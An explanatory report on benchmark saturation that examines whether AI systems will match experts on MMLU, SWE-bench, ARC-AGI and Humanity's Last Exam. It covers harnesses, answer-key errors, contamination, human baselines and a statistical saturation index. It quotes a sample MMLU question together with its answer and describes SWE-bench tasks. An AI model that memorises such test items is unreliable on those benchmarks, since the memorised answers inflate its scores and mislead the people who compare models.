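# Benchmark saturation: will AI systems match expert humans on MMLU, SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam by 2027 or 2028?

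## The forecast and the meanings of saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Companies usually release a new model with a technical report that includes a table comparing its benchmark scores with those of earlier models and rivals. A benchmark is useful for only a limited time. On GLUE, a collection of language tests from 2018, models passed the score of non-expert humans within a year, according to the newsletter article *BYOB*, and a harder version, SuperGLUE, replaced it in 2019. A speaker on Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from a research institute that tracks AI progress, said most new benchmarks stay useful for months and the very good ones for a year or two.

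This wearing-out is usually called saturation. One forecast is that the benchmarks in developers' technical reports will saturate by 2027 or 2028, with AI systems matching or exceeding expert humans on MMLU, SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam with questions from 57 subjects. SWE-bench consists of real problem reports from open-source software projects, and a system solves one when its change to the code passes the project's tests. ARC-AGI (the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) tests whether a solver can work out unstated rules in puzzles and, in its latest edition, games that people find easy. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, written by subject experts and filtered by reviewers in several rounds. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the set, explains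 that it was created because models had come close to perfect scores on many older tests.

### How a score comes about

A score such as GPT-6's on ARC-AGI depends on more than the model, which is the trained network that takes in text or images and produces text. It also depends on the harness, the software that writes the prompts, supplies tools such as a web search or a code interpreter, keeps notes between steps and feeds the result of each action back to the model. Whoever runs the test also picks a reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model uses before it answers. The benchmark's scoring rule then turns the answers into a number.

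Any of these can change a score considerably. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system built specifically for ARC-AGI-2, the second edition of the ARC puzzles. On the official results list of 3 February 2026, it solved 72.9% of the hidden tasks at $38.99 per task. GPT-5.2 Pro, a commercial model without such a purpose-built system around it, solved 54.2% of the same tasks at $15.72 per task. These results don't show how much of the gap came from Land's design and how much from spending about two and a half times as much.

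Different effort settings also make models hard to compare. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second edition, reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 34.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at high effort, while OpenAI's o1-pro scored 23.3% at low effort. These two scores don't show which model is stronger.

Scoring rules differ in how many tries they allow. Many coding results count only the first attempt (single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1). ARC-AGI-2 allows two attempts at each test grid, and the score is the share of grids the solver gets exactly right in each task, averaged over tasks. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) shows how a computing budget can limit the use of a second attempt. Entrants to the ARC contest must run their solver offline on four graphics processors within twelve hours. For one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, that comes to about 62,000 tokens (word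 fragments) per grid, which is enough for one long attempt but not for a second of the same length.

Some tasks also have answer-key errors, meaning that the official answer or test is wrong and a correct solution counts as a failure. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that 6.5% of MMLU questions have such errors. *BYOB* reports that OpenAI examined the problems its best model could not solve consistently in SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked selection from SWE-bench, and found that 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. These errors bring a benchmark's ceiling, the highest score a faultless system could get, below 100%. Scores above the ceiling are suspicious, because a system can reach them only by reproducing the key's mistakes.

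One reason a model might reproduce a benchmark's mistakes is contamination, which means that the benchmark's tasks or answers were in its training data. OpenAI gave three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) a SWE-bench Verified task number and a brief hint, and each could write out the original fix from memory, down to variable names and comments that appear nowhere in the problem description. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites the subtler finding that models given only the text of a problem report name the faulty file far more often in SWE-bench's own projects than in other projects. Both observations establish that contamination happened, but not how many points it added to the scores.

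The common defence is to hide the tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the 2025 ARC contest, describes 120 "semi-private" tasks, which are unpublished but given to commercial models during testing, and another 120 that are fully private. But hiding tasks does not settle what a score means. In *Measuring the Ruler*, Schmon argues that inferring an ability from a score has to be validated for each combination of benchmark and system, because two systems with different training histories can get the same score for different reasons.

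### What the forecast claims, and who has made it

The forecast sounds like one prediction and contains several, which can come true separately.

The forecast compares AI systems with expert humans, so checking it requires an expert score on each benchmark, and not all of them have one. It also requires AI systems to match experts on all four benchmarks, so the last one they match sets the date, and matching experts on only three would make the forecast wrong.

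The benchmark names are also ambiguous. "ARC-AGI" covers three editions of very different difficulty, and SWE-bench has several versions. *Normalising a Short AGI Horizon*, a personal blog post from 2025, lists Humanity's Last Exam at 20%, SWE-bench at 30% and ARC-AGI at 3% as the few tests still unsolved. It adds that a lighter version of SWE-bench was closer to 70% and that the first edition of ARC-AGI was more or less solved. If the post had listed those versions instead, two of the three tests would have looked nearly solved.

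"AI systems" in the forecast could mean a different specialised system for each benchmark, or one general model that has to match experts on all four without task-specific tuning (training, prompting or software made for one benchmark or its format). The forecast is much easier to meet if specialised systems count. Land's system would count only under that reading.

"By 2027" could mean by the first day of the year or by the last. The last day is the more common reading and gives AI systems more time, so the two deadlines are 31 December 2027 and 31 December 2028. A forecaster who names both has made two forecasts, and only the earlier one has much risk of being wrong.

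The full forecast is hard to attribute to any one person. *Normalising a Short AGI Horizon* comes closest in its choice of tests, mentioning all four, but it gives no deadline for them. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which places models, benchmarks and groups of people on a single scale of ability, is the closest match on dates. It finds that frontier models passed the "Domain Experts" level on technical and scientific tests in 2025. It expects them to reach the next level, "Top-Performer", by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That interval straddles the forecast's first deadline, but it applies to a higher standard than expert level.

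The study provides weaker support for the ARC-AGI part of the forecast because its single scale assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for machines. Some benchmarks were created because that assumption fails for their tasks. The study reports results with and without such benchmarks and advises treating the projected date with skepticism.

*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* predicted that if progress kept its pace, by mid-2027 there would probably be no benchmark score that could show what AI cannot do. *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, a review from August 2026, expected SWE-bench Verified to saturate within roughly a year.

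Bolder predictions for the same period concern broader abilities than these benchmarks test. In March 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that it expected systems with the intellectual ability of Nobel laureates in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected that prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027. Elon Musk, in a reply reported in Free Press Journal's *AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by 2027 end*, predicted that AI would match or exceed people in nearly every kind of digital work by the end of 2027. A model could match experts on all four benchmarks without fulfilling Anthropic's or Musk's prediction. However, boldness alone has been a poor reason to dismiss recent forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated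 it*, reviewed eighteen months of forecasts and found that most, including his own, had underestimated the pace of progress.

### Three meanings of one word

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* describes MMLU as saturated, with a best score of 91.8%. It forecasts that SWE-bench Verified will saturate within about a year, although the best systems already score 96 to 97% on it. The review therefore seems to use "saturated" in more than one sense.

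People use "saturated" to describe a benchmark in at least three ways. They may mean that models equal some human score on it, which is better called human parity. They may mean that the best scores are close to the ceiling, or that the benchmark can no longer distinguish the top models. The forecast that benchmarks will "saturate", "with" AI systems matching experts, combines the first two meanings as though one implied the other.

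Benchmarks often remain useful for separating better models from worse ones after models reach human parity. *BYOB* reports that models reached parity on GLUE within a year, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* reports that GLUE separated models for about two years in all. Together, these accounts imply that GLUE remained useful for roughly a year after models matched the human score.

On MMLU the order was different, and the complaint that the benchmark no longer separated models arose while most of them were still below the estimate for human experts, 89.8%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 passed the expert estimate in late 2024 with 91.8%. Between those dates, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* has four strong models within 4 points of each other, and it dates the loss of discriminating power to 2024. *BYOB* adds that models whose MMLU scores barely changed in this period made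 double-digit gains elsewhere.

The differences in MMLU scores still probably reflected something real, because the test has about 14,000 questions, and on a test that long a gap of 4 points is about ten times what chance would produce. But people had lost confidence that the differences reflected ability rather than prompt format or luck with faulty questions.

ARC-AGI-2 shows a third combination, in which the top scores are close together and near the ceiling but still below the human reference. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 led the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, with 95.8%, and four more models were within 2 points of it. The human reference on the same leaderboard is 100%, so strict human parity by that measure would take a perfect score.

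A benchmark can also fail to separate models because they all do badly on it, even though it is far from exhausted. In May 2025 the five best systems on ARC-AGI-2 scored between 1.6% and 3.0%, and its designers regarded any score under 5% as noise.

From here on, "saturation" means both that scores are near the ceiling and that the benchmark cannot separate the top models. "Human parity" remains a separate term.

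### Why human scores are hard to compare

Human parity means that an AI system's score matches a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. These groups vary widely. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* draws on baselines that range from crowd workers to specialists with doctorates. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a chart of AI approaching or exceeding "human performance" on several tests. According to the small print, the human lines are reference scores from each benchmark's own authors, and those for GPQA and MMMU are expert scores. Some of the other lines are not, so the chart does not compare AI with experts on every test.

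The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 follows from how the designers chose the tasks. They recruited members of the general public with no special training, and between two and ten of them tried each task. A task went into the evaluation sets only if at least two people solved it. The 100% shows that humans can solve the puzzles, which is what the designers wanted to know, but it is not the score of any individual.

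A panel's pooled score can be much higher than its members' individual scores. If each of ten people solves 60% of a set of puzzles, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least two of them solve any given puzzle is 99.8%. These figures are an illustration, and the real testers' average may have been higher or lower. The evidence for the first edition is more direct but comes from only two people, who scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks and between them solved every task.

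"Expert" is similarly ambiguous on tests that cover many fields, since no one is an expert in all 57 MMLU subjects. The expert score can combine the results of specialists who each answer only the questions in their own field, or it can come from one very able person who takes the whole test and will do badly outside their field. A model may score far above that person but below the combined specialists, so it could be reported as either better or worse than "experts".

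Human scores depend on the test conditions as much as on who takes the test. A programmer who has worked on a project for years will repair it faster than an equally good one who has never seen the code. A chemist with a search engine can answer questions that the same chemist could not answer in an exam hall. Pay affects how long testers persist, because a bonus for each correct answer gives them more reason to stay with a hard puzzle than a flat fee does. Models may get two attempts, a large computing budget and a harness with tools, so a fair comparison has to state the conditions for both humans and models.

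Better human baselines are possible but expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR would need two people for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, which comes to 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. The post also points out that benchmarks take so long to build that models may saturate them before they are finished. As tasks get longer and harder, the comparison with experts becomes more interesting, but good human baselines become scarcer.

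### A definition without people

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation without a human baseline, on the grounds that human scores are too often missing or inconsistent and that a benchmark can still distinguish between models that outscore people. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models perform statistically alike and are approaching the highest performance observed on it. If the top models perform alike but are not approaching that level, they call the benchmark stagnated. Stagnation can end. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, models clustered well short of the ceiling until a new kind of model pulled ahead, according to slides on the study from the EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind it.

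To put a number on this, the study takes the scores of the five best models, from $s_1$ for the best to $s_5$, and asks whether the distance between first and fifth is large compared with the noise. The noise comes from the fact that a test is a finite sample of questions. For a score $s$, written as a fraction, the standard error is roughly

$$SE(s) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

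where $n$ is the number of questions. A textbook would put $n$ itself under the fraction. Akhtar and colleagues use its square root, an "effective" size, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full $n$ the giants would have almost no noise and so would hardly ever register as saturated. The noise in the difference between first and fifth combines the two errors:

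$$SE_\Delta \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}$$

The ratio $R = (s_1 - s_5)/SE_\Delta$ is the distance divided by this noise, and the saturation index is $\exp(-R^2)$. If the five scores are identical, $R$ is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the scores spread out. The study labels values from 0.3 to 0.7 as moderate, from 0.7 as high and from 0.9 as very high, with two more bands below 0.3.

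One of its examples is Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The best model scored 99.2% and the fifth-best 98.2%. The square root of 500 is about 22, which makes the noise 3.4 points, the ratio 0.30 and the index 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gap between first and fifth was 11.4 points and the index was 0.22.

The study's choice of benchmarks suits the forecast well because its final 60 include MMLU, SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They selected text-only benchmarks with clear rules and usable leaderboards, taking those that appeared in at least five of the reports and adding others to fill gaps. On data that mostly predate 2026, 29 of the 60 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. The study did not count ARC-AGI among the saturated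 benchmarks, but newer scores have made that classification out of date.

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for causes. When they modelled all the factors together, age and test-set size had the most consistent links with the index. The trend with age alone was modest and not statistically significant: 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous 24 months were saturated, against 54.5% of those older than 60 months. Once they allowed for age, a benchmark's citation count made no reliable difference. Whether answers were multiple-choice or free text also made little difference. Benchmarks made by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, but the crowdsourced ones were older overall, so the two effects are hard to separate.

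The link with size is partly built into the arithmetic. The noise formula includes the number of questions, so a longer test with the same scores always gets a lower index. This is sensible, because a longer test does resolve smaller differences, but it means we learn less from this finding than from the one about age.

The most surprising claim is that benchmarks with private test sets had saturated about as much as public ones. The researchers therefore advise against relying on hidden tasks as a long-term defence. Their explanation is plausible, since developers can optimise for a familiar type of task without seeing the actual questions. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Even if models do so well on a private test that it can no longer rank them, it may still be a more trustworthy measure of what they can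 do than a public one.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. Leaderboards are incomplete, developers report results selectively, different leaderboards for the same benchmark use different set-ups, and a single snapshot cannot distinguish a lasting plateau from a pause. The study also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition, and the index does not show whether any room is left above it. LiveBench, a regularly refreshed test, scored 0.99 on the index with top scores around 79%. The researchers acknowledge this and call it stagnation, but a count of "high or very high" values includes such cases along with exhausted benchmarks.

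The bands depend heavily on the square root. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced it with the full number of questions, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their band. The larger denominator reduces the estimated noise, which lowers the index for every benchmark whose scores differ at all, so the figure of 29 out of 60 could only have shrunk. The index for Math-500, a clear example of very high saturation, fell from 0.92 to 0.14.

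### The index at work on ARC-AGI-2

The ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard is a good test case because the benchmark is small and the top scores are close. On 22 November 2026, the five best entries were GPT-6.2 (95.8%), GPT-6 (95.0%), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (94.2% each), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (93.8%). Leaderboard scores come from the semi-private set, which has 120 tasks according to both *ARC Prize 2025* and *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*.

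The first and fifth models are 2.0 points apart. By the study's default, the effective size is the square root of 120, or about 11. The noise is then 9.5 points, $R$ is 0.21 and the index is 0.96, which counts as very high saturation. If the effective size is all 120 tasks, the noise falls to 2.9 points, $R$ rises to 0.70 and the index falls to 0.61, which counts as moderate. The two calculations use the same models and scores and differ only in the exponent applied to the number of tasks.

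So the label deserves little weight, less than the comparison it is based on. On 120 tasks, a gap of 2.0 points amounts to between two and three puzzles. Under the conventional test, which the study also uses, a gap counts as real if it is at least 1.96 times the noise, which is 5.6 points with the full size and 18.6 with the reduced one. The 2.0-point gap is smaller than both, so whichever exponent one prefers, the leaderboard gives no good reason to think that GPT-6.2 is better at these puzzles than Claude Fable 5.2.

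The formula also somewhat understates how well ARC-AGI-2 can distinguish between models. A task with two test grids can earn half a point, which makes scores vary less than the formula assumes. More important, all five models attempted the same tasks. If they mostly fail the same ones, their errors are correlated, and the difference between two models' scores is less noisy than it would be if the errors were independent. Task-by-task results could therefore support a more precise comparison than the totals allow.

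The choice of which models to enter affects the index more than the exponent does. Three of the five leaders are from OpenAI. The formula allows this, but in the two sets of leaders that Akhtar and colleagues print as examples, for Math-500 and a science test called GPQA Diamond, every model is from a different developer. With one model per developer, the five leaders among entries since June 2026 are GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2, Inkling 2 Small from Thinking Machines (81.7%) and a DeepSeek V4.1 Flash model (78.1%). The spread is then 17.7 points, and the index falls to 0.20.

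| Scores entered | First minus fifth | Index with √n | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, five best models, 22 November 2026 | 2.0 points | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| ARC-AGI-2, best model from each of five developers, same date | 17.7 points | 0.20 | below 0.01 |
| ARC-AGI-2, five best systems, 14 May 2025 | 1.4 points | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Math-500, example from Akhtar and colleagues | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |

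The values of 0.96 and 0.20 measure different things about the same leaderboard. ARC-AGI-2 can no longer rank the top models, so it doesn't help someone choose between the latest models from OpenAI and Google. It still separates three developers from everyone else, which makes it useful for judging how far behind the open models are.

The rows for May 2025 and November 2026 have almost the same index, although the best systems solved about 3% of the puzzles in the first and about 95% in the second. The index measures only how close the scores are to each other, so it cannot distinguish a test that every system fails from one that the best systems have nearly solved. Anyone who uses it to check the forecast also has to read the scores. ARC-AGI-1 is a rare case where saturation is beyond dispute. Ten models from three developers have exactly 98.5% on the November leaderboard, so $R$ is zero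 and the index is 1 whatever the exponent.

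## MMLU: multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects

MMLU was the first of these benchmarks on which AI systems matched expert humans. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* as a harder test than GLUE and SuperGLUE. They wanted to measure what a model had learned from reading the internet, so MMLU has no large training set.

Graduate and undergraduate students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the US medical licensing exam and for the GRE, an admission test for American graduate schools. The 57 subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Of the 15,908 questions, about 14,000 form the test, with at least 100 in each subject. The rest serve as worked examples or are used to adjust a model's settings.

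Every question has four options and one official answer. One high-school mathematics question states that 4 "daps" equal 7 "yaps" and that 5 yaps equal 3 "baps", and asks how many daps equal 42 baps. The options are (A) 28, (B) 21, (C) 40 and (D) 30. 42 baps equal 70 yaps, which equal 40 daps, so the answer is C. Professional-level questions require more knowledge. One asks whether an encyclopedia salesman who ignored a "no salesmen" sign can claim damages after a buried explosive charge injured him in the driveway.

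In the original procedure, the model saw up to five solved questions from the same subject before the one it had to answer. It assigned a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most probable letter counted as its answer. The score is the percentage of correct answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. Developers later changed the procedure. OpenAI's test code, *simple evals*, gives no solved examples and has the model write out its reasoning before answering, which OpenAI considers closer to realistic use.

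### Where the expert figure comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the expert score of 89.8% without having experts take the test. They used the 95th-percentile scores from the exams that had supplied the questions, such as about 87% for the medical licensing exam. Where they lacked this information, they made an "educated guess". The people they report testing on MMLU questions were crowd workers without special training, who scored 34.5%.

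The estimate is a very high bar for any one person, but it is lower than "expert" suggests, because the candidates for a school exam are pupils and most candidates for a medical licence are still in training. The paper does not report how many subjects needed a guess, and it gives no margin of error. A model that scores 90% has matched an informed guess at how well strong candidates would do, each in their own subject. That supports a rough claim of human parity, but a difference of a point in either direction means very little.

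### From GPT-3 to the last published scores

In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and the smaller versions did no better than chance. The largest version's scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unclear whether simply making models bigger would lead to high scores on the test. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave scores of 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4.

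In December 2023, Google became the first to claim a score above the expert figure. *Gemini* (2023), its report on the first Gemini models, gives 90.04% for Gemini Ultra. The model wrote 32 separate chains of reasoning for each question. If enough of them agreed, it gave their answer. Otherwise it gave its single most likely answer without reasoning. With five solved examples and one answer per question, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, which was lower than GPT-4's score under the same conditions. The 90.04% score beat the expert figure by 0.24 points, or about 34 questions out of 14,000, which is no more than one standard error.

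Late 2024 is the safer date for when AI passed the estimate of expert human performance. o1 scored 91.8% then, 2 points above the estimate. OpenAI reported 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to *GPT-4.1 vs GPT-4o*, a page by promptfoo, which makes testing software.

Test conditions can change a score by more than even those 2 points. The promptfoo page lists GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, at 85.7%. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports 87.2% when it answers directly and 88.7% when it reasons first. Some of this spread may come from different releases of the model. But Wang and colleagues also tested the same models with 24 reasonable prompt wordings, and the wording alone generally changed an MMLU score by 4 to 5 points, and by 11 in the worst case.

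### The faulty questions

*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang et al., 2024) estimates that 6.49% of MMLU questions are faulty. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject, 5,700 in all, and published the result as MMLU-Redux. They checked whether the question and the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether the answer key gave that option. They looked for the original source wherever they could. The estimate weights each subject by its number of questions.

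Virology had the most faulty questions, 57 out of 100, and in 33 of them the official answer was wrong. Logical fallacies had 26 faulty questions, college chemistry 25 and professional law 18, while nine subjects had none. Many faults came from careless copying. In college chemistry, part of a long question sometimes ended up as option A, and the real option D was lost. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include.

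Virology matters less to the total than its error rate suggests, because it has only 166 test questions. Professional law has 1,534, and at an error rate of 18% it contributes about 276 of the roughly 910 faulty questions in the whole test, so nearly a third of the estimate depends on one sample of 100 law questions. The estimate also depends on what annotators count as a fault. In five of the subjects with many errors, agreement among three annotators ranged from 0.64 to 1 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement.

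Gema and colleagues stress that the faulty questions change how models rank. When they removed the faulty virology questions, one of Meta's Llama models rose from 16th place to first. This jump is less dramatic than it sounds because several models tied for first place and only 43 questions were left, so scores of 93% and 88% differ by only two questions. The change in scores is more informative, with leading models rising from around 58% in virology to around 90%.

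### What the errors do to the ceiling

Subtracting 6.49% from 100% gives a ceiling of 93.5%. This is too pessimistic, because a faultless system would still earn the point on some faulty questions. If two options are correct, it will pick the official one about half the time. If none is correct, it can still guess the official letter one time in four. Only a wrong official answer costs it the point every time. With $e_i$ for the share of questions with a given fault and $p_i$ for the chance of earning the point anyway, the expected ceiling in percent is

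$$C = 100 - \sum_i e_i\,(1-p_i)$$

The shares below are from Gema and colleagues, and the chances are assumptions.

| Fault | Share of questions | Chance of earning the point | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official answer is wrong | 1.42% | 0 | 1.42 |
| No option is correct | 0.62% | 1/4 | 0.47 |
| More than one option is correct | 1.54% | 1/2 | 0.77 |
| Question or options are unclear | 2.91% | 1/4 to 1 | 0 to 2.18 |
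| All faults | 6.49% | | 2.66 to 4.84 |

The ceiling is then between 95.2% and 97.3%, depending on how often a faultless system can work out what an unclear question means. At 91.8%, o1 was 3.4 to 5.5 points below that ceiling. If o1 did about as well on the faulty questions as a faultless system would, those questions account for between a third and three fifths of the points it missed.

The expert figure needs the same correction, because it comes from real exams with their own answer keys, not from the faulty copies in MMLU. If the faults lower scores at the rates in the table, candidates who get 89.8% on sound questions would score only about 85 to 87% on MMLU. GPT-4's 86.4% falls within that range. A fair comparison might therefore put human parity in March 2023, well before Google claimed it, provided the original exams had few errors of their own.

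### How much the models had seen before

Contamination, meaning test questions in a model's training data, could inflate scores and make models seem to match experts earlier than they really do. Early checks found little of it. *GPT-4 Technical Report* estimates, from 1,000 randomly chosen questions, that about 0.6% of MMLU was in GPT-4's training data.

Later tests of models' behaviour also suggest that they had memorised some MMLU questions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, gave models an MMLU question without its options, and some of them wrote out the original options exactly. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, hid one wrong option in each of 513 questions and asked six models to fill it in. Five of the models reproduced it word for word in 13 to 21% of cases. Some wrong options are easy to guess, such as the next number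 in a series, but guessing probably doesn't explain all the matches.

Measuring how many points contamination adds is much harder. Zhao and colleagues wrote a new test from questions on a wide range of websites, and GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it against 88.0% on MMLU. But they chose harder questions than MMLU's, reworded them, and often replaced one option with "None of the other choices". Any of these changes could lower the score of a model that had never seen MMLU, so the 14.6-point gap does not measure contamination.

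Reddy M and Karmakar estimated the gain at about 4 points on average, without measuring it. They multiplied each accuracy by the share of questions they had found online with answers (13.8% overall) and by a fixed factor of 0.4. Their accuracy figures also look wrong. GPT-4o gets only 58.8% on their 100 unaltered MMLU questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, gets 29.2%, barely above chance. These low scores seem more likely to come from a mistake in reading the models' answers than from a lack of knowledge.

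Models have memorised some of MMLU, and nobody has a reliable figure for how much this raised their scores. A gain of 2 or 3 points from memorisation would have been enough to put o1's score above the expert estimate.

### MMLU-Pro and the multilingual versions

By 2024 researchers needed a test that could again distinguish strong models. To build MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions (42%) that more than four of the models answered correctly. They added harder science and mathematics problems from other sources and used GPT-4 Turbo to raise the number of options from four to as many as ten, which lowers the expected score for random guessing from 25% to about 10%. Experts then reviewed the questions and found 350 wrong answers in the part taken from MMLU. Gema and colleagues report that some of MMLU's errors remained after this review.

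MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions. GPT-4o had the highest initial score, 72.6%, and led GPT-4 Turbo by 9 points, compared with about 1 point on MMLU. MMLU-Pro also requires more reasoning. GPT-4o gained 19 points when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 1.5 on MMLU. The choice of prompt mattered less than on MMLU, typically changing scores by about 2 points.

There is less evidence on how long MMLU-Pro could rank the best models. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) still used all of its questions in January 2026, but that study tests methods for estimating whether a model's answer is right, which only requires that the models make some mistakes.

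MMMLU is a translation of MMLU into other languages, and Global MMLU examined which questions are culturally biased. The law questions, for example, assume American law without mentioning it. Translations also keep the wrong answers in the English key unless someone corrects them, so the highest realistic score is probably similar to that on the English version.

By 2025, developers had begun to replace MMLU with harder tests, including Humanity's Last Exam. In August 2026, *From BERT to Frontier Agents* still listed o1's MMLU score as the best, although it was well over a year old and much stronger models had come out. The most likely reason is that developers had stopped publishing MMLU results. The multilingual version, MMMLU, may have lasted longer. A public leaderboard for it was still online in May 2026, but that does not show that developers cited it in their own reports.

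This habit of dropping old tests complicates any forecast about "the benchmarks developers cite". If developers stop citing a benchmark once it saturates, the ones they still cite will always look unsaturated. The forecast avoids this problem for MMLU only because it includes the test by name.

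## SWE-bench: repairing real software

SWE-bench requires a system to change a working program, whereas an MMLU answer is a single letter. After OpenAI published a cleaned-up version in August 2024, reports on new models routinely included SWE-bench scores. OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

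### One task from start to finish

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a fault (an "issue") and offer a change that fixes it (a "pull request"). The project's maintainers review the change and merge it into the main version if they approve. Each SWE-bench task comes from an issue that somebody has already fixed this way.

One task concerns a login function in Django, a toolkit for building websites, that queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. The AI system receives the issue and the whole project as it stood before the fix. It has to find the function among Django's files, work out what is wrong and edit the code. The human fix added two lines that end the function early if the username or the password is missing.

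The benchmark's software then runs two groups of tests on the edited code, neither of which the system ever sees. The first group fails on the old code and passes once the fault is fixed. The second group passed before the fix and must still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The system gets credit only if every test passes, and nobody reads the code.

### Three sets of tasks

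The original SWE-bench came out in 2023, with tasks collected automatically from 12 Python projects. OpenAI found several faults that made models look worse than they were. Some tests were so specific that they rejected correct fixes, some issue descriptions were too vague to act on, and some tests passed or failed depending on the operating system or Python version.

To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers working independently on each. Removing the faulty problems left 500, and most developers have since reported scores on this set.

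In September 2025, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI developers, introduced a separate and harder collection called SWE-bench Pro (*SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). A program searched each project's history for pairs of consecutive saved versions in which the later one fixed a bug or added a feature, made a failing test pass and left the other tests passing. Human experts then turned the developers' scattered notes into a problem statement and a list of requirements, and checked whether the tests were relevant and gave the same result each time.

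Pro's tasks require much larger changes than Verified's. Pro's reference solutions average 107.4 lines of code across 4.1 files, while the human fixes for Verified average about 17 changed lines in a sample from METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Pro covers Go, TypeScript and JavaScript as well as Python, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

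Pro has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public, 858 are held back for later use and 276 come from the private code of 18 start-up companies. The public tasks come from projects under strict "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to publish their own code on the same terms. Scale AI expected this to discourage developers from training on the code, but OpenAI later found some contamination in Pro too. The cases were rarer and milder than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete original fix.

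### From 2% to above 90%

In 2023 the best model solved about 2% of the original set. By early 2025, according to METR, the best models could solve 40 to 52% of Verified. OpenAI puts the best score at 74.9% in the summer of 2025 and 80.9% six months later, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the lead. In *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, Buntz (2025) lists GPT-5.2 at 80.0% and Gemini 3 Pro at 76.2%, but cautions that the developers reported all three models' scores themselves. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 was four or five tasks out of 500.

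The evidence for 2026 scores is weaker. CodingFleet's *AI coding progress tracker*, a company blog, puts the best model at 93.9% in June. The review *From BERT to Frontier Agents* puts the best systems at 96 to 97% in August. CodingFleet is a weak source, and it also lists a Verified score for March 2024, five months before Verified existed. Together, the two sources make a best score above 90% likely, but the exact figure is uncertain.

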